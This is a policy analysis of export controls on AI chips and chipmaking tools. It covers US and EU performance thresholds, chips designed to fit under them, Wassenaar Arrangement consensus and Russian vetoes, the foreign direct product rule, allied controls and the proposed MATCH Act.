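The EU's second threshold brought Nvidia's A100 under control. The chip's TPP of 4,992 is below 6,000, so the 2025 entry did not cover it. The 2026 entry does, because Nvidia designed the chip for data centres and its density of about 6.04 is just above 5.92. American exporters had needed a licence to send it to China since 2022.

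The US and EU lists still differ. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 spread over 900 square millimetres would have a density of about 5.6, which would put it on the US list but not the EU's. The EU has also not adopted the lower US band, 3A090.b. The RTX 4090 is dense enough for the EU's 2026 entry but is not covered because it is a gaming card. Manufacturers have designed products to fit even narrower gaps.

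### Chips that fit under the limits

Under the original entry of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had both arithmetic performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

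The A100 met the second test exactly, with an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and so needed no licence. The H800 followed, a version of the H100 that also needed no licence because its interconnect speed had been cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

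The slower links turned out to limit the chips only modestly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later said it had learned of chips outside the entry with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that overlapped communication with calculation so the chips spent less time waiting.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added a performance density test. The A800 and H800 then needed licences because Nvidia had not reduced their computing performance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that BIS also introduced a notification requirement for exports of certain chips just below the main threshold.

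Nvidia's next three data-centre chips for China each fell just below a different limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. The density rule meant that the H20 needed a large die. It uses as much silicon as the H100 for about 15 per cent of the arithmetic, and a chip with the same TPP would have needed a licence if its die were 740 square millimetres or smaller.

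In April 2025 BIS closed this gap without amending the entry, by informing Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, which TPP and performance density do not measure.

Designing a product to meet a published limit is legal, and if the limit is set at the right level, a chip just below it is what the regulator wanted. The A800 and H20 were a problem because they kept a useful property that the entry did not measure. A regime would have the same problem but would correct it more slowly, because every participant would have to agree to each change.

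### What peak arithmetic leaves out

A processor can work only as fast as data reach it, and for some tasks that matters more than its peak speed. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 57.

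At this task, the H20 is faster than a chip with almost seven times its TPP. The advantage shrinks when a server answers many users together, because the chip can reuse each weight it reads for several calculations. Training also depends more on arithmetic. A TPP limit therefore restricts training large models more than running them. Running them has become a larger share of AI computing as companies use models that generate long chains of reasoning.

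The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took memory into account in January 2026, when it began to review some licence applications for China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this treatment to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory that holds a model's weights and intermediate results. The chips remain on the control list, and the thresholds affect only how officials review applications.

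The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Both limits are just above the MI325X's figures, which suggests that officials chose the chips before setting the limits.

The definition of memory bandwidth leaves less room for redesign than the old interconnect test did. It covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. If a designer moves memory elsewhere and reaches it through a different connection, that traffic must still count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity or peak power use, but applicants must report all three and explain any change in specifications since the model's launch. An independent laboratory in the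 United States must test samples from every shipment, so BIS does not have to rely on the data sheet.

Clustering is a harder problem because it concerns the number of chips rather than their design. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, more than one H100. The seven H20s take up more space, use more electricity and spend more time exchanging data, but a buyer with enough money can make up for much of the difference. A per-chip threshold cannot limit combined TPP. For remote access, BIS has instead counted the combined TPP of a data centre since November 2026.

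TPP also treats one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations. If engineers learn to train good models with 4-bit numbers, a chip that supports them becomes more useful while its TPP stays the same. TPP is also a theoretical peak that real software never reaches, so a Chinese chip with weaker software may do less useful work than an Nvidia chip with the same TPP. These are reasons to review the measure regularly, but it is still useful because exporters can calculate it from published figures and laboratories can check it. The results of a test of actual AI performance would vary with the model and the programmer's skill.

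### The presumption for advanced chips

A foundry often does not know what the chips it makes can do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found in January 2025 that a foundry's customers could misstate a chip's performance to avoid the controls. According to BIS, contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the final product. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor from Huawei, a company that TSMC could not legally supply.

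BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. It therefore requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that any logic chip they export falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre if the chip is made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors. Such chips include processors for phones, televisions and cars.

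The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS vets approved designers and began with a list of 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and supply information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
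- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- **An approved packaging firm makes the same attestation.** The first list had 24 firms, including TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

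Companies can estimate the transistor count without knowing what the circuits do. They multiply each die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then add up the dies in the package. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors and Apple's 2023 phone processor has 19 billion, so a limit of 30 billion easily separates the two. The transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but the foundry can verify it.

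The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant chip designers' authorised status to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, an applicant would keep authorised status for 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

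In November 2026 BIS removed the two transistor-count routes for many designers. According to the National Law Review, the change applies to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in a country the EAR lists in its groups for national-security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These designers must now generally be approved or authorised. Chinese companies don't qualify for either status, because the 2025 rule excludes firms with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries. A Chinese phone-chip designer that could once rely on TSMC's transistor count now needs a US licence.

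Another provision requires a licence for 3A090.a chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the foundry sends them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this affects friendly countries too. Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

The effects appeared within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained licences. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China, and that the rule affected chips for phones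 and self-driving cars. The article describes the presumption as new, although it dates from January 2025 and BIS had only reduced the ways around it. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that Tom's Hardware did not say how many shipments were held or for how long.

The presumption departs somewhat from the regimes' method, in which a list entry describes an item and two identical items have the same classification whoever designed them. Under the US rule, two identical phone processors can now face different requirements if one was designed in California and the other in Shanghai. BIS can run such a system because only a few foundries can make advanced chips, and most of them depend on American technology and comply with American rules. The presumption has much less effect on chips that Huawei designs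 and SMIC makes inside China.

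## Getting a chip control agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The US and EU thresholds for AI chips apply only to exports covered by US or EU law. To make one of these thresholds a common standard, a government would have to get it added to the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, and all 42 participating states, including Russia, would have to agree. Many of the other participants have been trying to cut off Russia's supply of military technology since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

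### From proposal to list entry

Only a government can submit a proposal, although the idea often comes from a company, a defence ministry or a licensing officer who has noticed that exporters misread an entry. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the procedure as it stood in about 2013. The proposing state fills in a form with thirteen sections. It must give the current and proposed wording, explain why the item matters militarily, and state whether buyers can get the item elsewhere and whether governments could control it in practice. It usually uploads the form to a secure system in early March.

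The Experts Group, the technical body that reviews the lists, meets for two weeks in June. It considers about 60 proposals in an average year. Some pass quickly. For others, small working groups look for a threshold or exemption that everyone can accept. At the end of the meeting, the group polls every state on every proposal. Talks continue over the summer, and the experts meet again in the autumn.

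If no state objects by then, the text goes to the plenary, the Arrangement's decision-making body, which usually meets in December. If any state still objects, the participants either drop the proposal or carry it over to the next year. Under an unwritten rule, they must withdraw and reformulate a proposal that has been pending for three years.

An approved text then has to enter national law. Governments whose laws refer directly to the Wassenaar list can apply a change at once, but others need up to a year. The EU update adopting the Arrangement's December 2025 decisions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

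This timetable is less of an obstacle for AI chips than it may seem. In November 2022, Nvidia was offering the A800, which exposed the weakness of the original US interconnect test. If a government had proposed a performance density test in March 2023, the plenary could have approved it on 30 November 2023, six weeks after BIS announced its own correction. The EU would probably have needed most of another year to adopt it. In the 1990s, computer controls took around two years from proposal to national implementation, and delegates had to guess how far computers would have advanced by then.

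The quick timetable assumes that nobody objects, but even a well-meaning delegation could find grounds to object to a chip entry. Wassenaar's criteria include whether an item is a key element in developing, producing or using military capabilities, whether buyers can get it from non-participating states, and whether governments can control it. Taiwan and China, which are both outside the Arrangement, make AI chips. The proposer would also have to argue from military uses, because keeping a technological lead is not among the criteria.

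A sceptical delegation could also cite the Arrangement's experience with computers. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, when networking undermined the hardware thresholds, the participants kept a reduced control on large purchases and turned their attention to the software that links computers. The drafting guidelines discourage definitions that depend on end use, so the proposer might have to argue that a phrase such as "designed for data centres" describes the chip itself.

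Experts can often answer objections like these with a different threshold or a clearer note. They can do little when a government objects for political reasons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), does not require a state to explain its refusal. Such refusals predate the war in Ukraine. According to the 2013 account, several states had already vetoed every list change in a given year to make a wider political point.

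### What Russia reportedly blocked

The Wassenaar Arrangement treats all discussions among participants as confidential, and the chair's statement on 2025 lists the agreed changes without mentioning failed proposals or who opposed them. Outsiders therefore know about Russia's vetoes only from officials' remarks and from researchers with good contacts. The evidence of these vetoes is much better for some technologies than for others.

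The evidence is most direct for quantum technology. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's review of 2023 for SIPRI, says that Russia reportedly blocked US proposals to control certain quantum technologies. It cites a public talk by Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time. Estevez represented one side of the dispute, but he was in a position to know.

In March 2023, the Dutch government announced national controls on advanced chipmaking tools and indicated that it would also propose them to Wassenaar. The trade minister warned that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. The public evidence from 2023 on chipmaking equipment therefore shows what a well-informed government expected, but not how Russia responded.

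The evidence on AI chips is more indirect. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that the Arrangement had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. SIPRI also named semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the subjects that participants had discussed there and later controlled on their own. "Semiconductors" could mean chips, the tools that make them, or both. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the EU's 2026 update includes additional commitments that member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". The update also covers advanced computing chips. So delegates probably worked on a chip entry in Vienna, where the Arrangement meets.

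WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), drawing on a European Parliament research briefing, describes the EU's 2025 update as an expansion to technologies that Russia had blocked. The new items it lists include advanced computing chips, but also peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids and seem to belong to the Australia Group's field, where Russia has no vote. The list is therefore not a reliable record of Russian vetoes. The European Commission's white paper of January 2024 cautiously referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

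Russia has probably vetoed an AI chip entry, but nobody has published the text of the proposal or the date of the objection. The dates of the US controls limit what Russia could have blocked. BIS released its first chip entry in October 2022, seven months after the usual deadline for that year's proposals. Unless a government departed from the normal schedule, a proposal modelled on that entry could not have reached Wassenaar before March 2023, and one with the performance density test could not have reached it before March 2024.

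Russia's attitude appears to have changed with the war. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, the participants agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced processors. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written in late 2024, suggests that Russia stays in the Arrangement partly for international status. Membership also lets it block proposals that would harm its interests and keep the Arrangement from being used against it.

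### What the participants still agree on

Participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement have changed its control lists at every plenary with public results since Russia invaded Ukraine, although the German research institute SWP wrote in 2023 of a "freeze" of the Arrangement due to Russia's actions. The 2022 plenary was also the first since 2019 because the pandemic had prevented meetings in between, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

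| Plenary | Main changes to the lists |
|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion |
| 30 November 2023 | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components; revised entries for high-performance electronics, sonar and encryption |
| 4–5 December 2024 | Updated controls on intrusion software and network surveillance, according to NTI |
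| 3–4 December 2025 | Revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites; some sensors and underwater equipment removed |
| December 2026 | No result public by 4 December |

The entry for 2024 is the least certain. NTI dates that meeting to 3 December, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) gives 4–5 December, so NTI's summary may contain other errors. NTI also reports that the participants had reached no consensus on quantum computing.

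Much of the work in 2025 was maintenance. According to the chair's statement for that year, some of the revised laser entries cover lasers common in the car, shipbuilding and aerospace industries. The participants also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems that they considered no longer militarily significant. Manufacturers gain from changes like these, and Russia has little reason to oppose them. The participants could still tighten the list too, even in electronics, as the new controls of 2022 and 2023 show.

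The 2026 plenary, with South Korea as chair, was to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. In August, the head of the Arrangement's secretariat called the lists a global standard and said that the participants update them every year (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). He also reported regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the Arrangement.

The Arrangement as a whole is therefore not paralysed, though that description is much closer to the truth for new controls on the technologies that the United States and its allies consider most strategic. Even in these fields, the Arrangement produced more than its own list shows. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* explains that Russia's veto led a growing number of states, and eventually the EU, to adopt their own controls on items that governments had proposed and discussed there. Experts who had spent months debating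 definitions in the Arrangement could use them in these controls.

Despite these shared discussions, the EU and US set different thresholds for AI chips. An agreed Wassenaar entry would at least have given exporters in different countries a common definition to start from.

The forum's usefulness also depends on who attends. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and, according to SIPRI, "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". This matters for chips because BIS has more experience than any other agency with how companies design chips to fall outside the control entries. The December 2025 plenary still agreed on list changes, so the restrictions did not stop routine work. They may have done more damage to difficult proposals, which need long technical talks between governments.

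### Using another regime

Russia could also block a chip control in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) or the MTCR, because it belongs to both and both decide by consensus. China, the main target of such a control, belongs to the NSG and could veto it there too.

The NSG can still agree on matters close to its purpose. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 its participants revised controls on heavy water and on graphite for nuclear reactors, even though they failed for the second time running to agree on a public statement. But AI chips are a poor fit, because the proposer of a list change is asked on the group's form to describe the item's non-nuclear uses and the effect on non-nuclear trade, and nearly all trade in AI chips is non-nuclear.

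The Australia Group looks more promising because neither Russia nor China takes part. At the June 2026 plenary, participants expressed concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of Alexei Navalny and strongly condemned any use of chemical weapons against Ukraine (Australia Group, 2026). They also updated the control lists again. The group had already tightened its entry for machines that build DNA and RNA, a technology that, like AI chips, has many legitimate users and improves quickly.

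The group, however, deals with chemical and biological weapons. Its participants discussed the benefits and risks of AI in 2026, and one could argue for controlling chips because AI models might help someone design a pathogen. But a chip's design does not reveal its use, so such a control would have to cover nearly all advanced chips to address a very small share of their uses.

Using the group for such a broad purpose could also damage its chemical controls, which some outsiders already distrust. *Revising Export Control Lists* cites the complaint that 24 of the 63 chemicals then on the group's list of weapons precursors were not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries outside the group saw this as a restriction on trade that the treaty was meant to protect. The group replied that people had sought, or were suspected of seeking, those chemicals for weapons, a defence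 it could not use for a general control on data-centre chips.

The Australia Group also decides by consensus, so a consensus rule does not by itself prevent a regime from keeping up with new technology. The rule works there because the participants broadly agree on whom and what they want to stop.

### Removing Russia or changing the rule

In January 2024, American and EU officials began to discuss what became known as "Wassenaar minus one", a term that covers both expelling Russia from the arrangement and carrying on without its agreement.

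One political argument for expelling Russia is that most participants regard its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* notes. But the Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a state, and they require consensus for all decisions, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. CSIS found few cases of any multilateral body expelling a member. One of its examples is the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. CSIS also warns that an attempt to expel Russia might drive other states away.

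Even a failed attempt to add a chip control could disrupt the Arrangement's other work. The plenary adopts its budget and its list changes by consensus. Russia currently lets most of the routine work through, but it could respond to the attempt by blocking both. The other participants would be risking an annual update that covers weapons and hundreds of industrial goods for the sake of a few contested entries.

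Changing the consensus rule would also need Russia's consent, because the rule covers decisions about the Arrangement itself. With majority voting, states such as India might question the value of a list on which others could outvote them. A more modest reform would let a state decline to apply a new entry without blocking its addition to the list. Russia arguably has this freedom already, because a footnote to the Initial Elements records that Russia, France and Ukraine view the dual-use list as a reference list to help governments select goods for control.

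Russia probably wouldn't accept the reform, because by standing aside it would give up most of what its veto achieves. The veto lets Russia keep an item off a list that many countries copy, including some outside the Arrangement, though it can't stop another government from controlling the item at home. For several years the veto also kept such items off the EU's common list, because the Commission could generally add only what the member states had agreed to control internationally.

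The other 41 states can continue informally without Russia's agreement. They could finish a text in the usual technical talks, let Russia object at the end, and then adopt the text in their own laws. CSIS reports that VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, asked governments to do this. In May 2024, EU ministers called for a law that would let member states formally adopt Wassenaar controls even if Russia blocked them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

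The most practical remedy is for the other 41 participants to adopt the control informally, without Russia, and many governments have already done so in part. But all 41 are unlikely to join. While Russia blocks a chip entry, no other participant has to state its position, and some may be glad of that. European governments, for example, worry that China would see a control aimed at it as a provocation. Under an informal arrangement, each government would have to decide whether to apply the control and at what threshold.

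Adding a chip to the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list would also commit participants to notify one another when they refuse a licence to export it, if the reasons for refusal are relevant to the Arrangement's purposes. If only national lists cover the chip, participants can share this information but have not committed to do so.

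## Controlling chips without consensus

If Russia vetoes a chip control in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government can still adopt it at home, but its companies lose sales and the control achieves little if foreign competitors supply the same goods. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have tried several ways to get other producing countries to adopt similar controls outside the Arrangement.

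### Which producers have to take part

How many countries need to cooperate depends on whether buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a Dutch refusal is enough to keep new ones out of China. The Dutch have barred these sales since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Immersion lithography is an older method that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both sell machines for it, so controlling them requires both the Netherlands and Japan. American and Japanese companies compete with each other in etching, which carves material from the silicon wafer, and deposition, which adds thin layers to it.

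The minimum coalition for controlling chipmaking tools is therefore the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Germany and South Korea would make it more secure, since German companies supply ASML with optics and lasers and South Korean companies make some tools.

Controlling the supply of finished AI chips requires cooperation from at least the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. If only American designers stopped selling, a Chinese company could design its own chips and order them from TSMC in Taiwan. If Taiwan refused too, Samsung's foundry in South Korea would be the obvious alternative. All the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory outside China are also based in these three countries. Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states matter for enforcement, but they don't make advanced AI chips that could replace the withheld ones.

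The United States, the Netherlands and Japan still don't apply the same rules to chipmaking tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron are.

### Applying US law to foreign factories

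The quickest way to deal with a foreign supplier is to bring its products under American law through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan for a cloud company in Shanghai. TSMC would need an American licence to ship the chip, even though no American company takes part in the sale and the chip never enters the United States.

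The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains a rule for advanced computing that sets conditions on the product and its destination. The chip has to be a listed item, and one with a TPP above 4,800 falls under entry 3A090. Its production also has to have involved American technology. A chip can meet this condition if a "major component" of the factory is a direct product of certain US technology or software. Major components include any equipment essential to production, even testing equipment. A single American etching machine on TSMC's production line could therefore satisfy the condition, as could a machine that a foreign company built with the specified American technology.

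Finally, the seller has to know, or have reason to know, that the chip is going to one of the countries the rule covers, such as China. The rule also applies if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips go to a data centre elsewhere.

If the chip meets these conditions, it becomes subject to the EAR, and TSMC then checks whether the sale needs a licence, as an exporter in California would. If the British designer's customer were a university in London, the chip would fail the destination test in the 2024 text. (The separate requirements that BIS placed on foundries in November 2026 might still apply.)

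In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the method to chipmaking tools, because Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that relied on American technology. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created one rule for certain tools going to arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and another for a wider set of tools going to named companies. Under either rule, a chip inside a machine can bring the whole machine under US law, for example if a Korean toolmaker installs a controller chip that a foundry made with American equipment. BIS says companies should presume that any chip was made with at least one American tool, because such tools are so common in chip factories.

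BIS exempted many exports from countries on a list that includes the Netherlands and Japan. It reasoned that these countries' governments belonged to the multilateral regimes and had the legal power to impose their own controls on the important tools. Under the rule for tools going to embargoed countries, other countries could also gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. South Korea was not on the list, so the rules could apply to Korean toolmakers until it adopted such controls.

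The United States can apply the foreign direct product rule without any foreign government's consent, and the rule works well as long as manufacturers need American technology. But it gives them a reason to replace American parts. And if a foreign company breaks the rule, BIS may need help from that company's government to investigate, which is harder to get if the government objects to the rule.

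### The 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools

The October 2022 controls barred American toolmakers from many sales to China, while their foreign competitors could keep selling there. The United States therefore negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reportedly reached an agreement early in 2023. They never published its text, so outsiders know its contents mainly from press reports and the national regulations that followed.

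*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS report by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, describes the laws the Netherlands and Japan used to impose their controls. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Neither government needed Wassenaar's approval or a new law.

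Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese companies might have bought some of the machines anyway, because they were expanding quickly, but the delay gave them a strong reason to buy early.

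The allied controls were also narrower. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told the US Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip production in China, which American citizens could not do without a licence. He also expected neither country to restrict sales to named Chinese companies, as the US Entity List does, or to control exports on the grounds that they would help China build its own chipmaking tools. Wolf spoke before the two governments announced their plans, but CSIS still considered his description accurate about two years later. CSIS adds that US officials usually refuse licence applications for China, whereas Japan reportedly did not plan to presume refusal.

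The agreement still closed part of the gap between the three main suppliers, and the Dutch later went further. In September 2024, ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over licensing of two of the company's immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X against tougher legislation, cites this as evidence that negotiation works. But the United States had already extended its own controls to the two machines, so pressure and negotiation both played a part.

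### Matching controls country by country

BIS began a more open arrangement in the same month. It added quantum computers, certain chipmaking equipment and other emerging technologies to the US list, and required licences to export them to most of the world. It also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets an American exporter ship one of these items without an individual licence if the destination's government has adopted an equivalent control on it. BIS publishes a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

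Britain had already imposed controls on quantum and semiconductor technologies in April 2024, and Canada added its own that July. Under the exception, such controls benefit a country commercially because its companies can buy the matching American goods with less paperwork.

Governments can take part in this system one item at a time. A country might control quantum computers as the United States does but not certain chipmaking equipment, and it would lose the benefit only for that equipment. In Wassenaar, its objection would have kept the item off the common list. But exporters have to check which governments have matched each entry. The exception doesn't cover the AI chips in entry 3A090, for which the United States has kept its own country rules.

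### The EU's 500 series

European Union member states issue export licences individually but use a common control list, Annex I to the Dual-Use Regulation. The European Commission updates the list through delegated acts, which change technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more months.

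According to the National Law Review, the Commission's changes to the EU control list have to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties. The Commission therefore lacked the usual basis for listing an item that Wassenaar had not adopted, even if every EU government wanted the control. Governments could act separately under Article 9, as the Dutch did, but exporters might then face different lists in different member states.

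In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that the member states confirm international commitments to control items blocked by the impasse. It could then add those items to the EU control list by delegated act. The member states confirmed the first commitments on 23 May 2025, and that year's update put quantum computers and very fast chips into a new 500 series of entries that apply only in the EU. On 15 April 2026 they informed the Commission of further commitments. These led to the November 2026 entries for a wider range of data-centre chips and more of the equipment for making advanced chips.

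The new equipment entries cover machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for extreme ultraviolet lithography, inspect the masks that carry circuit patterns, or clean individual wafers. Some other additions, including heat-resistant ceramics and certain power semiconductors, have little to do with AI. The EU can therefore use this method for many kinds of blocked proposal, although its own governments must still agree on them.

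The EU's ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia uses the same Annex I, so the newly listed items fell under that ban from 20 November 2026. Keeping an item off the Wassenaar list no longer guarantees that Russia can buy it in Europe.

### What allied governments can control

The 500 series covers only one kind of control, a list of items. Allen and Goldston compared the legal powers of the United States with those of its main technology partners, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and found larger differences in other kinds of control.

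| Type of control | United States | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can go beyond the regimes' lists | Generally can too |
| Named buyers | Broad Entity List | None in the EU; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| End uses | Include advanced chip production in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services by citizens | Include support for advanced chip production in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
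| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

EU governments must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company, and their powers over end uses also raise questions. Some partners have other laws that partly fill the gaps. South Korea has used its industrial technology law to stop companies transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from supporting the Chinese chip industry.

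Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea show why the lack of a foreign direct product rule matters. In July of that year, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal because the controls covered only exports from Japan, not goods that Japanese companies made abroad.

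CSIS doesn't attribute all the differences to weak laws. The Netherlands and Japan already had the powers they used in 2023 but still took months to put controls into force. Governments also have to want a control and have enough staff to enforce it. Allied reluctance may reflect poor American diplomacy, fear of losing business in China or a different view of the threat, and none of these would disappear if every ally copied the American statute.

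### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have proposed giving the allies a deadline. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require the administration to seek equivalent Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools and, if negotiations failed by the deadline, to extend American controls to the foreign machines. Extending them would largely end the special treatment BIS gave the two countries in December 2024.

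The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give officials 90 days to identify the critical equipment and the Chinese factories that warrant controls. Negotiations with the allies would begin immediately. After 240 days, the officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted the required controls, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then extend US controls to tools from the named countries, for instance by restricting the American components inside them.

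One waiver could extend the deadline by up to 60 days, but only if an ally was taking concrete steps to align. An ally that later adopted the controls could regain its exemption, and could lose it again by weakening them. The act would expire after five years.

The Senate version leaves the administration more discretion. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a deadline of 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. The Commerce Department would have to act only if diplomatic options were exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security.

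Supporters want to stop China from using immersion machines to make advanced AI chips. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make processors for Huawei, although industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

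The toolmakers would lose a large market. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Some of that money pays for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors, whose share of tool sales in China has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. The machines also make older chips for cars and consumer electronics, so the restrictions would affect those industries as well as AI.

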